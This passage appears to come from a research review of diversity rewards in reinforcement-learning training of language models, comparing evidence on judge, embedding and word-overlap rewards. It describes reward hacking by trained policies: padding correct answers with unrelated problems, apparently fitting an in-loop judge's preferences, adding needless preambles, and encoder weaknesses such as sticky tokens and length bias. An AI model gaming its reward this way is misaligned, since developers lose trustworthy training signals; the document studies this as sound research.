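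These results show that rewarding embedding distance preserved approaches no more reliably than rewarding correctness alone. This doesn't establish that DQO's policy learned to exploit the encoder, because coverage could be just as low if the reward was too weak or targeted the wrong kind of difference.

Lee and colleagues traced where DIVER's rewarded diversity came from. Between steps 25 and 100, DIVER-TD's word-overlap score improved while its coverage stayed below GRPO's. They split the improvement in the score into three parts: greater distance between solutions with the same approach, greater distance between solutions with different approaches, and a change in how many pairs were of each kind. Greater distance between solutions with the same approach accounted for 80.6% of the improvement.

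That percentage is less damning than it sounds. When 60 of 64 solutions share an approach, 88% of all pairs are same-approach pairs, so rewording every solution equally would put most of the gain in those pairs. Still, if the policy had raised its score mainly by finding new approaches, the gain would have appeared in the third part. But DIVER-TD counts words, so advocates of semantic rewards would have predicted this result. A reward based on approaches would be a harder test of their position.

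### Rewarding a judge's count of approaches

Lee and colleagues ran that test on the 3B model. They kept DIVER's framework but replaced its word and equation scores with verdicts from an in-loop judge, the open 35-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. For each problem, this judge grouped the correct rollouts by approach, using the same instructions as GPT-5.2, which remained the held-out judge.

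They tried three formulas for rewarding a rollout in a cluster of n. *Sqrt* gives 1/√n and *Linear* gives 1/n. *Sqrt+prior* gives √(3/(n + 2)), which falls more gently because eight rollouts give only a rough idea of how common an approach is. A rollout alone in its cluster gets 1 under all three. In a cluster of eight, it gets 0.35 under *Sqrt*, 0.13 under *Linear* and 0.55 under *Sqrt+prior*.

| Training | cov@16, held-out GPT-5.2 | cov@16, in-loop Qwen | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@32 (%) |
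|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.302 | 2.031 | 15.19 | 60.30 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.702 | 27.81 | 64.44 |
| Sqrt | 1.426 | 1.657 | 29.71 | 65.04 |
| Sqrt+prior | 1.499 | 1.786 | 29.43 | 64.30 |
| Linear | 1.492 | 1.708 | 29.53 | 66.22 |

According to the held-out judge, GPT-5.2, all three policies ended with fewer approaches than plain GRPO. In the Sqrt run, coverage fell 18% from the starting model under the in-loop judge, Qwen, and 38% under GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 found more approaches than Qwen in the starting model and the GRPO policy, but fewer in every policy trained on Qwen's verdicts. In the Sqrt run, this reversal happened within the first few training steps.

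Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned the in-loop judge's preferences instead of broadening its approaches. If so, it wrote solutions that Qwen would classify as different and GPT-5.2 would classify as the same.

### Does the gap between the judges prove it?

In simple reward hacking, the rewarded measure rises while the real goal suffers. The in-loop scores fit this pattern poorly, because the real goal suffered but the rewarded measure rose little, if at all. Even under the judge whose verdicts it had trained on, Sqrt ended slightly below GRPO. Linear was level with GRPO, and only Sqrt+prior scored higher, by 0.08.

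The policies trained with the bonus stayed close to GRPO under Qwen but dropped well below it under GPT-5.2. If the bonus had simply been too weak to offset the narrowing that comes with training for correctness, they should have stayed close under both judges. We would expect the observed pattern if surface variation replaced lost approaches just well enough to hold the in-loop score steady, and it is the best argument for Lee and colleagues' conclusion.

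The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Each judge reward has only one reported run, but all three runs scored between 2.3 and 3.1 standard deviations below GRPO's average over three seeds. Lee and colleagues also tried other settings of the prior and saw no difference in how well approaches survived.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper's appendix reports a similar one for a policy trained with no judge in the reward. GPT-5.2 counted 0.17 more approaches than Claude for the starting model, but 0.24 fewer for the DIVER-TD policy. That policy was trained on word overlap, so it couldn't have learned Claude's preferences. Its gap is about as large as the gaps between GPT-5.2 and Qwen for the judge-trained policies, which range from 0.22 to 0.29.

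So perhaps any reward that encourages surface variation produces solutions that Claude and Qwen tend to separate and GPT-5.2 tends to merge. That would still be an exploit, but it would exploit a weakness that several judges share rather than one specific to a single judge. GPT-5.2 may also be merging some solutions that really differ. It agreed with people more often than Claude did on clear cases, but those solutions came from models that hadn't been trained on a diversity reward.

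Claude's verdicts on the judge-trained policies would help separate these explanations, but Lee and colleagues applied Claude only to the policies in the earlier table. Reading the judge-trained policies' solutions would help even more, but the paper prints none of them. Its one full example of clustering uses solutions from a different model, Qwen3-8B-Base. It is therefore unknown whether the policy kept Qwen's score up by changing its headings or notation, adding verification steps, or doing something else.

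The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one 3-billion-parameter policy, one in-loop judge and one way of adding the bonus, and Lee and colleagues say that larger models need testing. It supports fairly well the limited claim that a judge can sort ordinary solutions sensibly but fail to preserve different approaches when its verdicts become the reward. The stronger claim, that the policy learned what this particular judge rewards, is plausible but not established.

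### Better accuracy with fewer approaches

The judge-trained policies used fewer approaches but were no less accurate. Their pass@1 was 1.6 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO's in the same table, though the lead shrinks to about a point when measured against GRPO's three-seed average of 28.4%. Their pass@32 ranged from just below GRPO's to 1.8 points above it.

This matters for DARLING because its evidence in mathematics is accuracy scores. A higher first-attempt score doesn't show that a policy has learned more approaches, since Lee and colleagues found the two moving in opposite directions. Surface variety alone might even improve accuracy. Hu and colleagues sorted GRPO rollouts by DIVER's word and equation measures and trained separate models on the more and less varied ones. Training on the more varied set gave test scores 1.8 points higher in mathematics and 2.6 points higher in other subjects.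 DARLING's gain of 7.6 points at pass@128 is harder to explain without some additional approaches, but only a direct count could confirm them.

*Rewarding the Rare* has such a count, and it points the other way. Hu and colleagues, a different team from DIVER's, also rewarded rare clusters chosen by a judge, and in their human check the trained model never covered fewer known ideas than the untrained one. Yet they counted ideas among however many of 32 attempts were correct, whereas Lee and colleagues fixed the number of correct solutions. That difference alone could account for the disagreement. d'Aliberti and colleagues give the expected count for K attempts:

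expected distinct solutions = sum, over all solutions, of 1 − (1 − P × q)^K

Here p is the chance that an attempt is correct, and q is a given solution method's share of the correct attempts. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and its correct attempts split 90 to 10 between two methods. In 32 attempts, it produces correct solutions by 1.23 distinct methods on average. If training makes it right 30% of the time but shifts the split to 97 to 3, the average is 1.25. The count rises slightly even though the policy has become much less varied.

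The two rewards also train the policy differently. Lee and colleagues add the bonus to the outcome reward, so a group of eight correct rollouts still produces a strong training signal, which depends entirely on the judge. In *Rewarding the Rare*, the cluster weight multiplies an advantage that is already zero in such a group, so wrongly splitting a cluster changes nothing. Disguise can still help when some rollouts are wrong, because a correct copy that the judge splits off keeps its full advantage while the copies left in the larger cluster lose part of theirs. But the undisguised copies also keep a positive advantage, so training never discourages them merely for being common.

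## The case that the leak lies in how the rewards are combined

A policy gains from a flaw in a diversity measure only if the text that exploits it doesn't lower the rest of the reward. According to the third position, the leak therefore comes more from the quality score, and how it is combined with the diversity reward, than from the diversity measure itself. The best-known example comes from DQO, the embedding-based method of Chen and colleagues.

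### A second problem after the answer

Chen and colleagues trained a policy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with an outcome reward plus their diversity reward. The policy learned to answer correctly and then keep writing. In their example, the problem is to find how many coins Gretchen has if she has 70 gold coins, 30 more than she has silver ones. The policy gives the right total, 110, marks it as the final answer, and then writes a multiple-choice question about the units digit of a sum of powers of five and starts to solve it.

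The extra problem isn't penalized, and it moves the response's embedding away from those of the other responses in its group. The reflections that Li and colleagues' 4-gram policy added after its boxed answers weren't penalized either. Word counts and embeddings have different weaknesses, but in both experiments the checker graded only the answer.

Chen and colleagues then multiplied the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response, so that off-topic responses would earn a smaller bonus. The policy learned to exploit this reward too. One prompt asks how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to over five days. The response gives the correct answer, 5, then adds "Bobby's dog is on a diet" and goes on to pose and solve a new problem about how long Bobby walks the dog. The second problem is similar enough to the prompt to earn the bonus, and it still makes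 the response different from the others in its group.

Chen and colleagues did not see the exploit when a reward model scored the whole response, and they used one for their main experiments. With it, DQO roughly matched GRPO on a single attempt at GSM8K (76.3% against 76.8%) and did better over ten attempts (91.2% against 87.9%). The evidence about the exploit is limited, since the paper prints only one example of each version and doesn't report how often either occurred. They also acknowledge a drawback of the remedy, which is that many reasoning tasks use an outcome reward precisely because it needs no reward model.

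A simpler fix would be to end the response at the marked answer, or to measure diversity only up to that point. Chen and colleagues don't report testing either. Both would prevent the policy from earning diversity reward for text after the answer, such as the text about Bobby's dog, but it could still pad the text before the answer.

A reward model doesn't protect quality either if the diversity term is strong enough. DQO's formula includes a constant that limits how heavily it penalizes similar answers. When Chen and colleagues doubled the diversity weight, accuracy on a single attempt was 76.7%. When they also cut the constant to a tenth of its normal value, accuracy fell to 63.5%, while the share of distinct 4-grams rose from 54% to 88%.

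### Paying only correct answers

DIVER keeps the outcome reward and restricts the bonus instead. Hu and colleagues use this rule:

reward of a correct answer = 1 + weight × min(diversity score, cap)

reward of a wrong answer = 0

The weight gradually shrinks during training, so that the policy explores early and concentrates on accuracy later.

To test the rule, they trained other policies that received the bonus for every answer or only for wrong ones. Responses became extremely long in both cases, and test accuracy dropped sharply. A length penalty kept the responses shorter but did not restore accuracy, so length was not the underlying problem. Diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness on a hard problem, and these policies could collect the bonus without solving it.

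Advocates of semantic rewards would consider DIVER's word and equation measures weak, but changing which responses received the bonus was enough to determine whether training worked. This supports the third position, that the leak lies in how the rewards are combined.

The rule doesn't prevent the exploit that DQO's policy used, because the response about Gretchen's coins was correct. The cap helps somewhat, since padding earns nothing more once the diversity score reaches it. The shrinking weight helps less than it appears to, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it in groups where every rollout is correct, and such groups become more common as the policy improves.

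Hu and colleagues also prove that adding the bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, but this result doesn't fit their own formula. By their derivation, the bonus for a finished answer depends on that answer's diversity score, so the more unusual of two equally long correct answers earns more, even though both get the same outcome reward. The protection against gaming therefore has to come from the cap and the restriction to correct answers.

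### Adding the scores or multiplying them

When quality is a matter of degree, a developer can't just exclude wrong answers. Li and colleagues multiply quality by diversity because the two scores have different scales, and if they were added, the policy might learn to raise one without improving the other.

Suppose a good but common answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.3 for diversity, while a nonsensical one scores 0.2 and 1.0. The nonsensical answer wins if the scores are added (1.2 to 1.1) and narrowly loses if they are multiplied (0.20 to 0.24). If the reward model had given it 0.3 for quality, its product would have been 0.30 and it would have won either way. Multiplication still lets an answer with half the quality make up for it with twice the diversity.

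With an outcome reward, multiplying the scores has the same effect as DIVER's rule. Wrong answers get zero, correct ones get their diversity score, and text after the answer still isn't penalized. DARLING multiplied the scores throughout its two comparisons with a 4-gram reward, and the results give the third position mixed support. In mathematics, the classifier did much better than the 4-gram reward, so the choice of measure matters even when the scores are combined in the same way.

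The open-ended comparison fits the third position better. There, a reward model scored each whole response, so padding could lower the score, and the crude measure did little visible harm to quality.

### A quality gate

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) replaces the trade-off with a threshold. Its method, MoDA, uses a *quality gate*, which gives the diversity reward only to responses above a set quality. The threshold varies by prompt because a reward model's scores run higher on some prompts than on others.

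Before training, a frozen copy of the starting model answers each prompt five times, and a reward model scores the answers. MoDA then sets:

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

gate = 1 if a response scores at least the threshold, and 0 otherwise

If the five scores were 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α were 0.5, the threshold would be 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 3. This is a modest standard, since a response scoring 3.5 would pass even though the starting model averages 4.

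During training, the policy answers each prompt six times, each time under a different instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no description, so the policy has to develop its own differences between them. Each response then receives:

reward = quality reward + 100 × gate × distance − penalties

The distance is half the cosine distance to the nearest of the other five responses, so two near-copies both score badly, however far they are from the rest. The quality reward rises with the reward model's score but levels off on either side of the threshold, so a response that has passed the threshold gains mainly by moving away from its nearest neighbour.

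The penalties cover excessive length, the wrong language, and faulty formatting or mentions of the role. They are there because the gate doesn't catch faults that its reward model fails to mark down. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that without the language penalty, some policies mixed languages and their quality fell. The problem was so severe with GLM-4-9B, a Chinese open model, that the penalty had to be much larger.

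For Qwen3-8B without step-by-step thinking, MoDA raised average accuracy on seven general benchmarks from 62.9% to 73.2%, and the average cosine distance between ten answers to the same open-ended prompt from 0.132 to 0.482. DARLING, retrained on the same model with its original recipe, reached 62.7% and 0.185. On one of the four diversity tasks, which asks for plausible follow-up papers to earlier research, MoDA raised distance only from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell slightly.

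The ablations isolate the effect of the gate. In the table, "sum" means a weighted sum of quality and diversity with no gate. Accuracy is averaged over the seven benchmarks and measured both with an ordinary prompt and with the role instructions used in training.

| Training | Accuracy, ordinary prompt (%) | Accuracy, role prompts (%) | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.9 | 56.6 | 0.145 |
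| Quality only | 63.2 | 61.8 | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1 | 10.7 | 0.993 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 0.204 |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5 | 5.7 | 0.976 |
| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6 | 5.4 | 0.970 |
| MoDA, diversity weight 100 | 73.2 | 71.6 | 0.257 |

This is the strongest evidence for the third position. Both policies with a weight of 100 trained on embedding distance, but under the role prompts the ungated one answered 5.4% of questions correctly and the gated one 71.6%. The ungated policy could reach a distance of nearly 1 by writing responses that had little to do with one another or, judging by its accuracy, with the question.

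The gate has a smaller effect on diversity. A plain sum with a weight of 1 also kept accuracy high and reached a distance of 0.204, compared with 0.257 for MoDA. The gate's main benefit is that developers don't have to find a safe weight. MoDA's distance is lower here than in the main results, where training on Qwen3-8B lasted twice as long.

Using a reward model as the gate closes the gap after the answer but opens others, because the gate takes on the reward model's biases. This one scores long answers higher. After training, GLM-4-9B opened its responses with needless phrases such as "As a model...", and its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Removing the preambles raised the score to 3.3, recovering about two fifths of the loss. Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on reached a distance of 0.909 on open-ended prompts, but its NoveltyBench quality score also fell, from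 4.90 to 3.39.

### When the group average cancels the bonus

The combination can also fail in the opposite direction, by leaving the policy with no reason to vary its answers.

Gao and colleagues calculate that plain GRPO removes part of an added bonus based on pairwise distances. In a group of two, both answers have the same distance, so GRPO removes the whole bonus, whatever its weight.

Multiplication is worse. Take this reward, which has the same structure as DARLING's:

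reward = quality × (1 + weight × distance)

Suppose the answers have qualities of 0.8 and 0.6 and are 0.5 apart. With a weight of 0, the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. With a weight of 2, the rewards are 1.6 and 1.2, and the advantages double to +0.2 and −0.2. The bonus strengthens the push towards the better answer, especially in pairs that are farthest apart. If both answers had a quality of 0.8, both advantages would be zero no matter how far apart the answers were.

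A larger diversity weight can therefore speed up the collapse it is meant to prevent. Gao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3.5-9B on open-ended prompts, using a reward model to score quality and an encoder to measure distance. With diversity weights of 0.25, 1 and 2, the average distance between answers late in training was 0.193, 0.186 and 0.147, respectively.

Their correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with its effect on the whole group:

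advantage = group size × (mean reward of the group − mean reward the group would have without this answer)

An answer now gets credit for making the others in its group more distinctive. Groups of two need a modified version, because there is no distance to measure when only one answer remains. The next table gives the number of distinct answers among ten, as counted first by NoveltyBench's classifier and then by Claude Sonnet 5.5, which judged fewer prompts.

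| Training | Group size | Diversity weight | Distinct, classifier | Distinct, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 4.33 | 4.09 |
| GRPO | 2 | 0.25 | 3.10 | – |
| GRPO | 2 | 1 | 3.19 | – |
| GRPO | 2 | 2 | 2.65 | 2.27 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 2 | 4.56 | 4.36 |
| GRPO | 8 | 2 | 3.51 | 2.81 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 2 | 4.55 | 4.15 |

Larger groups help GRPO because they preserve part of the bonus, but in groups of eight it still ended with about one fewer distinct answer than Team-GRPO.

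If the bonus is added, a developer can compensate by multiplying its weight by 3 in groups of four, or by 7/3 in groups of eight. No change of weight compensates exactly when the reward multiplies quality by distance, but in Gao and colleagues' calculations for groups of eight, the best weight recovers an average of 96% of the attainable group reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't solve the problem. In a group of two, it preserves which response is better but discards how much better it is. In larger groups, its effect is irregular. Gao and colleagues tested a choice among four options where the stated reward would be highest if the model picked the best one 54% of the time. With groups of four, GRPO picked it 88% of the time without the division and 70% with it. With groups of eight, the figures were 80% and 72%.

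These results make it harder to blame a particular measure when a policy becomes narrow despite a diversity reward. The encoder or judge may be at fault, or the algorithm may have removed much of the bonus. Team-GRPO follows the stated reward more closely, but restoring the bonus to full strength also gives the policy more to gain from any flaw in the measure.

### Good answers that only look different

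All these safeguards act on quality, and rewording a good answer barely changes its quality, so if the original passes the gate, the reworded copy usually will too. Lee and colleagues' judge-trained policies earned the bonus only for correct answers and still lost approaches, so a stricter standard of correctness would not have prevented the loss.

The responses printed in *Forty Shades of Blue* include both real and superficial variety. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, MoDA's policy gave 40 different shades and the starting model gave 18. When asked for a well-received book, the starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contain the word "night".

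Other examples are less convincing. For a request for one rum cocktail, the six roles produce six names, but the "Jungle Drifter", the "Midnight Mallard" and the "Phantom of the Caribbean" all combine dark rum with pineapple and lime juice. Much of the difference is in the presentation, which includes a ghost story and a speech by "The Archivist of Oasis Prime". For a request for a random chess move in reply to 1. b3, one role uses headings such as "Domain" and "Focus", and another produces a move for White instead of a reply. Two others produce almost the same numbered analysis and the same move.

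MoDA's overall figures can't separate the two kinds of variety. Its main diversity score is an average cosine distance, close to what the policy trained on. On the same prompts, the score from a separate classifier that estimates whether two answers differ in meaning rose much less, from 0.400 to 0.472. That classifier also uses sentence embeddings, but from a different encoder.

Gao and colleagues' results are a better answer to the objection. Their policies trained on embedding distance multiplied by a reward model's score, and Claude, which had no part in training, still counted more distinct answers from Team-GRPO than from GRPO. Asked for a random prime below 50, GRPO's policy chose 23 in seven of ten attempts, while Team-GRPO's gave six different primes. Team-GRPO's advantage over the starting model was small, however, at 4.36 distinct answers against 4.09. When suitably combined with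 the reward model's score, embedding distance preserved variety that training would otherwise have removed, but it added little new variety.

In mathematics, the defenders' evidence hardly addresses the objection. Hu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rank solutions from several methods, and DIVER's came first 76.4% of the time. They take this as proof that their measures capture more than surface variation. But the ranking criteria were completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency, none of which depends on whether two solutions use different approaches.

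Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini which model's answers were more diverse. On GSM8K it gave DQO 0.5 and GRPO 0.2. Its explanation mentions varied strategies, but the examples it cites are phrases such as "Let's denote the total number..." and the labelling of steps. In a small human study covering 18 prompts from four tasks, people also tended to find DQO's answers more diverse, but they were not asked to judge approach separately from presentation. Lee and colleagues counted the approaches used by models trained with DQO and DIVER, and found fewer than in the untrained models.

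## Does embedding distance track a difference in content?

An embedding reward depends on the assumption that answers with distant vectors differ in content. Lee and colleagues tested this assumption on ordinary mathematics solutions, without training a policy. After light rewording, two solutions with the same approach were typically farther apart than two solutions with different approaches. Cosine distance did no better than counting shared word pairs.

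### Human labels for eighty pairs

Lee and colleagues took 20 problems from the MATH training set and chose four pairs of correct solutions to each. They labeled two of the four pairs as sharing an approach and two as not sharing one. Each problem's pairs came from a single model, much as the rollouts in a training group come from a single policy. Seventeen annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, judged the pairs without seeing these labels. Each pair received two judgments.

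The two judgments agreed for 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80%, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. People often disagree about what counts as a different approach in some branches of mathematics, so no measure could match all their judgments.

Lee and colleagues compared the labels with two measures. Bigram distance is the proportion of neighbouring word pairs in two solutions that occur in only one of them. Cosine distance was calculated from the embeddings of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an open encoder with 8 billion parameters. Both measures sometimes put solutions that use the same method far apart and solutions that use different methods close together. In one example, two solutions use the discriminant but arrange the algebra differently, while a third uses another method in notation close to the second's. Both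 measures put the first and second solutions farther apart than the second and third.

### Shared text and paraphrase

Most correct solutions to a problem restate its conditions, begin with the same setup and format the answer in the same way. Lee and colleagues measured this overlap by calculating what share of a problem's correct solutions contain each word, then averaging over all the words in a solution. For the median problem, the average word appeared in 61.2% of the correct solutions.

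They then split the problems at the median by how much text their solutions shared. Both measures were much worse at separating same-approach from different-approach pairs in the half with more shared text. Each half had only ten problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A plausible cause is that an encoder produces one vector for the whole solution, and the few lines that distinguish the approach may have little influence on it.

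Paraphrase causes the opposite error, making similar solutions look different. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions at two levels without changing the approach. The lighter rewrites changed local wording or notation, for example turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. The heavier ones also changed the overall presentation, such as from compact to verbose. The lighter rewrites alone pushed same-approach pairs farther apart than the original different-approach pairs, and the heavier ones added little further distance.

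The test shows that rewording can add more distance than a new approach does. This is the comparison that matters for a reward, since a policy can do either. The test doesn't show that the measures ignore the approach altogether, because the different-approach pairs kept their original wording.

In *PLDiv*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) report a paraphrase test in which embeddings did much better than word counts. They took 90 mathematics problems, nearly all from OlympiadBench, with two correct solutions each. GPT-5.6 gradually replaced the steps of the second solution with paraphrases of the first solution's steps, until the whole second solution was a paraphrase of the first. A good diversity measure should fall as this happens. The embedding-based measures fell for 85 to 89 of the 90 problems, while the proportion of distinct word pairs fell for only 53 and a measure based on BLEU fell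 for 66.

Two differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Ba and colleagues compared steps at matching positions, so shared text elsewhere in the solutions had less influence. Their paraphrases also had to keep every number in a step, whereas Lee and colleagues allowed rearranged equations. An encoder may therefore recognize a reworded step quite well but still give misleading distances between whole solutions.

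### Telling three approaches from two

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the measures could rank sets of solutions. They sampled 32 solutions per problem from each of three models and had GPT-5.2 group the correct ones by approach. They then drew two sets of four solutions, one covering exactly one more approach than the other, and checked whether the more varied set had the higher diversity score, where guessing would be right half the time. They repeated the draw 500 times per problem.

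Cosine distance, bigram distance and three other measures did well at telling a set with one approach from a set with two. All of them did much worse at telling two approaches from three, or three from four. The pattern was the same on OlympiadBench problems.

Some of that drop comes from the design of the test. Four solutions form six pairs, and Lee and colleagues spread the solutions over the approaches as evenly as possible. The table shows how many pairs in each set use different approaches.

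| Comparison | Less varied set | More varied set | Different-approach pairs, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approach against two | 4 | 2 + 2 | 0 against 4 |
| Two against three | 2 + 2 | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 against 5 |
| Three against four | 2 + 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 against 6 |

The finer comparisons differ by one pair instead of four, so the signal is much smaller relative to the noise in the average distance. A low score on them doesn't prove that a measure has stopped responding to the approach. If nearly all of a policy's rollouts have converged on one approach, the first comparison is more relevant, and both embeddings and simple word counts pass it.

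A test on individual pairs avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues checked how often two solutions that took different approaches were farther apart than two that took the same approach. Of the three measures they compared, cosine distance did worst on all three models' solutions, and bigram distance did best on two of the models. The third measure, RPD, uses a language model to break each solution into steps and then compares the steps' embeddings. It did no better than bigram distance, so splitting solutions into steps does not reliably fix embedding distance.

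The result from Lee and colleagues counts against the general claim that embeddings are better than words at recognizing a different method. It doesn't support the 4-gram reward that DARLING outperformed, because they found that word pairs tracked approaches better than sequences of three or four words.

### How reliable are GPT-5.2's labels?

The tests on sets and single pairs use GPT-5.2's groupings, because labelling thousands of solutions by hand would have been impractical. Lee and colleagues checked this judge against the 80 human-labelled pairs. It matched the final label for 85% of them, slightly more often than two annotators agreed. On the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed, it made two mistakes.

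The judge's instructions had been written using separate examples, so the 80 pairs were a fair test. Early versions often led the judge to split solutions over notation, formatting or an extra verification step. The final version lists these as differences to ignore and instructs the judge to merge solutions when in doubt.

GPT-5.2 did less well on the disputed pairs. It agreed with 85% of the labels, or 68 out of 80, and 62 of those matches were on clear pairs. It therefore matched the researchers' ruling on only 6 of the 16 pairs that had divided the annotators. Claude Sonnet 5 also agreed with 85% of the labels, but its total works out to 57 clear pairs and 11 disputed ones.

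Two judges with the same overall score can therefore make quite different mistakes. This matters most for the finer comparisons, where a third or fourth approach may be a borderline case. Random errors in the labels would make every measure look worse than it is by pulling its score towards 50%. Lee and colleagues report, however, that their conclusions held when Claude replaced GPT-5.2.

### What happens when a text mixes subjects

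Encoders also have weaknesses unrelated to mathematics. An encoder first gives each token a vector that depends on its context, then pools these vectors into one for the whole text, often by averaging them.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, calculate what averaging does to meaning. If a text has k sentences whose vectors lie an average distance D apart, then:

average distance from the text's vector to its sentences = 1 − √(1 − D × (k − 1)/k)

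If a text's vector is the average of its sentences' vectors, ten sentences with an average cosine distance of 0.6 from each other will be an average of 0.32 from the text's vector. The more varied the sentences are, the less the text's vector resembles them. Real encoders don't simply average finished sentence vectors, but Gao, Xu and colleagues tested one on groups of ten sentences and found that the predicted relationship held closely.

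They also lengthened sentences from scientific abstracts in several ways and measured the average distance between the resulting texts. Repeating each sentence ten times reduced this distance somewhat, and combining each sentence with nine random ones reduced it about three times as much. When all the texts mix many subjects, their vectors move toward the same average.

Padding can increase or decrease the distance between a policy's answers, depending on how far apart they start. Suppose unrelated passages lie 0.6 apart, and each answer is padded with its own unrelated passage of equal length. If the encoder averages the two halves, the distance between two unrelated answers falls from 0.6 to 0.43, while the distance between two identical answers rises from 0 to 0.21. In this calculation, padding increases the distance whenever the answers start less than 0.33 apart, which is likely when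 they all answer the same prompt.

Topic drift of this kind can therefore raise a distance reward, and DQO's policy found it in training.

### Length and the narrow cone

Many encoders place all their vectors in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts are close together. Gao, Xu and colleagues found that the average distance between sentences was about 0.8 with the encoder all-mpnet, 0.6 with bge-large and 0.2 with e5-large. They describe the three encoders as broadly comparable in practical tasks, so a narrow cone doesn't necessarily ruin the ranking of texts, but it does shrink the reward. A developer who switched from all-mpnet to e5-large without changing the diversity weight would cut the typical bonus to about a quarter.

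When embeddings lie in a narrow cone, differences in meaning may be small enough for differences in text length to outweigh them. Liu and Shu (2026) show that this can happen in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. They cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The table converts their similarities to distances. Unlike the other two encoders, DeBERTa was not trained to judge sentence similarity.

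| Encoder | Mean distance, random comments | Mean distance, comments cut to 10 words | Mean distance, comments cut to 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.032 |
| BGE | 0.480 | 0.548 | 0.388 |
| all-mpnet | 0.889 | 0.85–0.88 at all lengths | 0.85–0.88 at all lengths |

Adding words to comments cut the distance between them by two thirds with DeBERTa. The distance also clearly shrank with BGE, but all-mpnet showed no steady trend. A reward based on DeBERTa or BGE distances could therefore favor short answers, whatever their content.

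The direction of the length bias can change with the kind of text. On Stack Exchange answers, length hardly affected BGE distances, while all-mpnet distances grew with length up to about 40 words. Liu and Shu conclude that nobody can predict the direction without testing.

Length could therefore raise or lower a distance reward, depending on the encoder. The experiment measured existing human-written texts, so it doesn't show whether a policy would learn to exploit this effect. It also gave every comment in a set the same length limit, whereas a policy could make one rollout much longer than the others.

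Lengthening answers purely by repetition seems to lower the policy's reward, because it can bring their embeddings closer together. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) reports that the cosine similarity between the questions "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42 when each was repeated 100 times, so the distance fell from 0.94 to 0.58. Adding new but irrelevant text, however, could raise the reward.

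Embedding distance also depends on where a difference appears in the text. Most encoders cut off text beyond a maximum length, as *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) points out. A reward that uses such an encoder can't register a new method that appears after the cutoff, and a policy with long answers could collect the whole bonus by varying only the text before the cutoff. The paper's software can encode a long text in chunks and pool the results, but pooling dilutes each chunk's effect on the embedding.

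"The series converges" and "The series does not converge" contradict each other but share most of their words, so an encoder may place them close together. A reward based on embedding distance would then fail to reward a real difference in content, but this error would not let a policy increase the distance by rewording.

### Sticky tokens

Some tokens also distort distances. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, searched 40 encoders and found 868 "sticky" tokens. Repeatedly inserting one into a sentence pulls its similarity to other sentences towards a fixed value, usually the encoder's average. In Sentence-T5-base, the Romanian word "lucrarea" pulls similarities towards about 0.8, while "and" has much less effect.

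Many sticky tokens are control markers or fragments of foreign words, but others are ordinary English words, such as "neighbouring" and "witnessed" for one version of BGE, and "carpet" and "human" for one version of E5. The likely mechanism is attention, which determines how much each token influences the others in an encoder. In Sentence-T5-base, sticky tokens received an unusually large share of attention, and the distortion grew in the later layers.

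Inserting sticky tokens can more than halve an encoder's search score. On NFCorpus, a test of document search, Sentence-T5-base scored 28.6 normally, 28.5 with ordinary tokens inserted and 13.7 with sticky ones. Other encoders were more robust. On SciFact, another search test, UAE-Large-V1 fell only from 73.9 to 72.6.

For unrelated texts, the pull towards the average usually raises similarity, which would lower a distance reward. Rollouts for the same prompt tend to be more similar than average, so the pull could lower their similarity and raise the reward. If two answers had a similarity of 0.95 under Sentence-T5-base, adding "lucrarea" to one might lower the similarity towards 0.8, raising their distance from 0.05 to as much as 0.2. The gain would probably disappear once every rollout in the group contained the same word.

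Chen, Wang and colleagues inserted the tokens themselves, usually eight at a time, and searched for them using short sentences. Their work doesn't show whether a policy would find such a token in training. The policy would first have to produce the token often enough for the reward to reinforce it, and eight tokens might have less effect in a long solution.

### The encoder determines which differences count

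Changing the encoder can change both the size of these errors and the kind of diversity the reward measures. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. Under all-mpnet, which represents meaning, the average distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the model essays. Under an encoder trained to represent writing style, it was 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the model essays. The human essays were far more varied in style but hardly more so in subject matter. In mathematics, a reward based on a style encoder would mainly favor surface variation.

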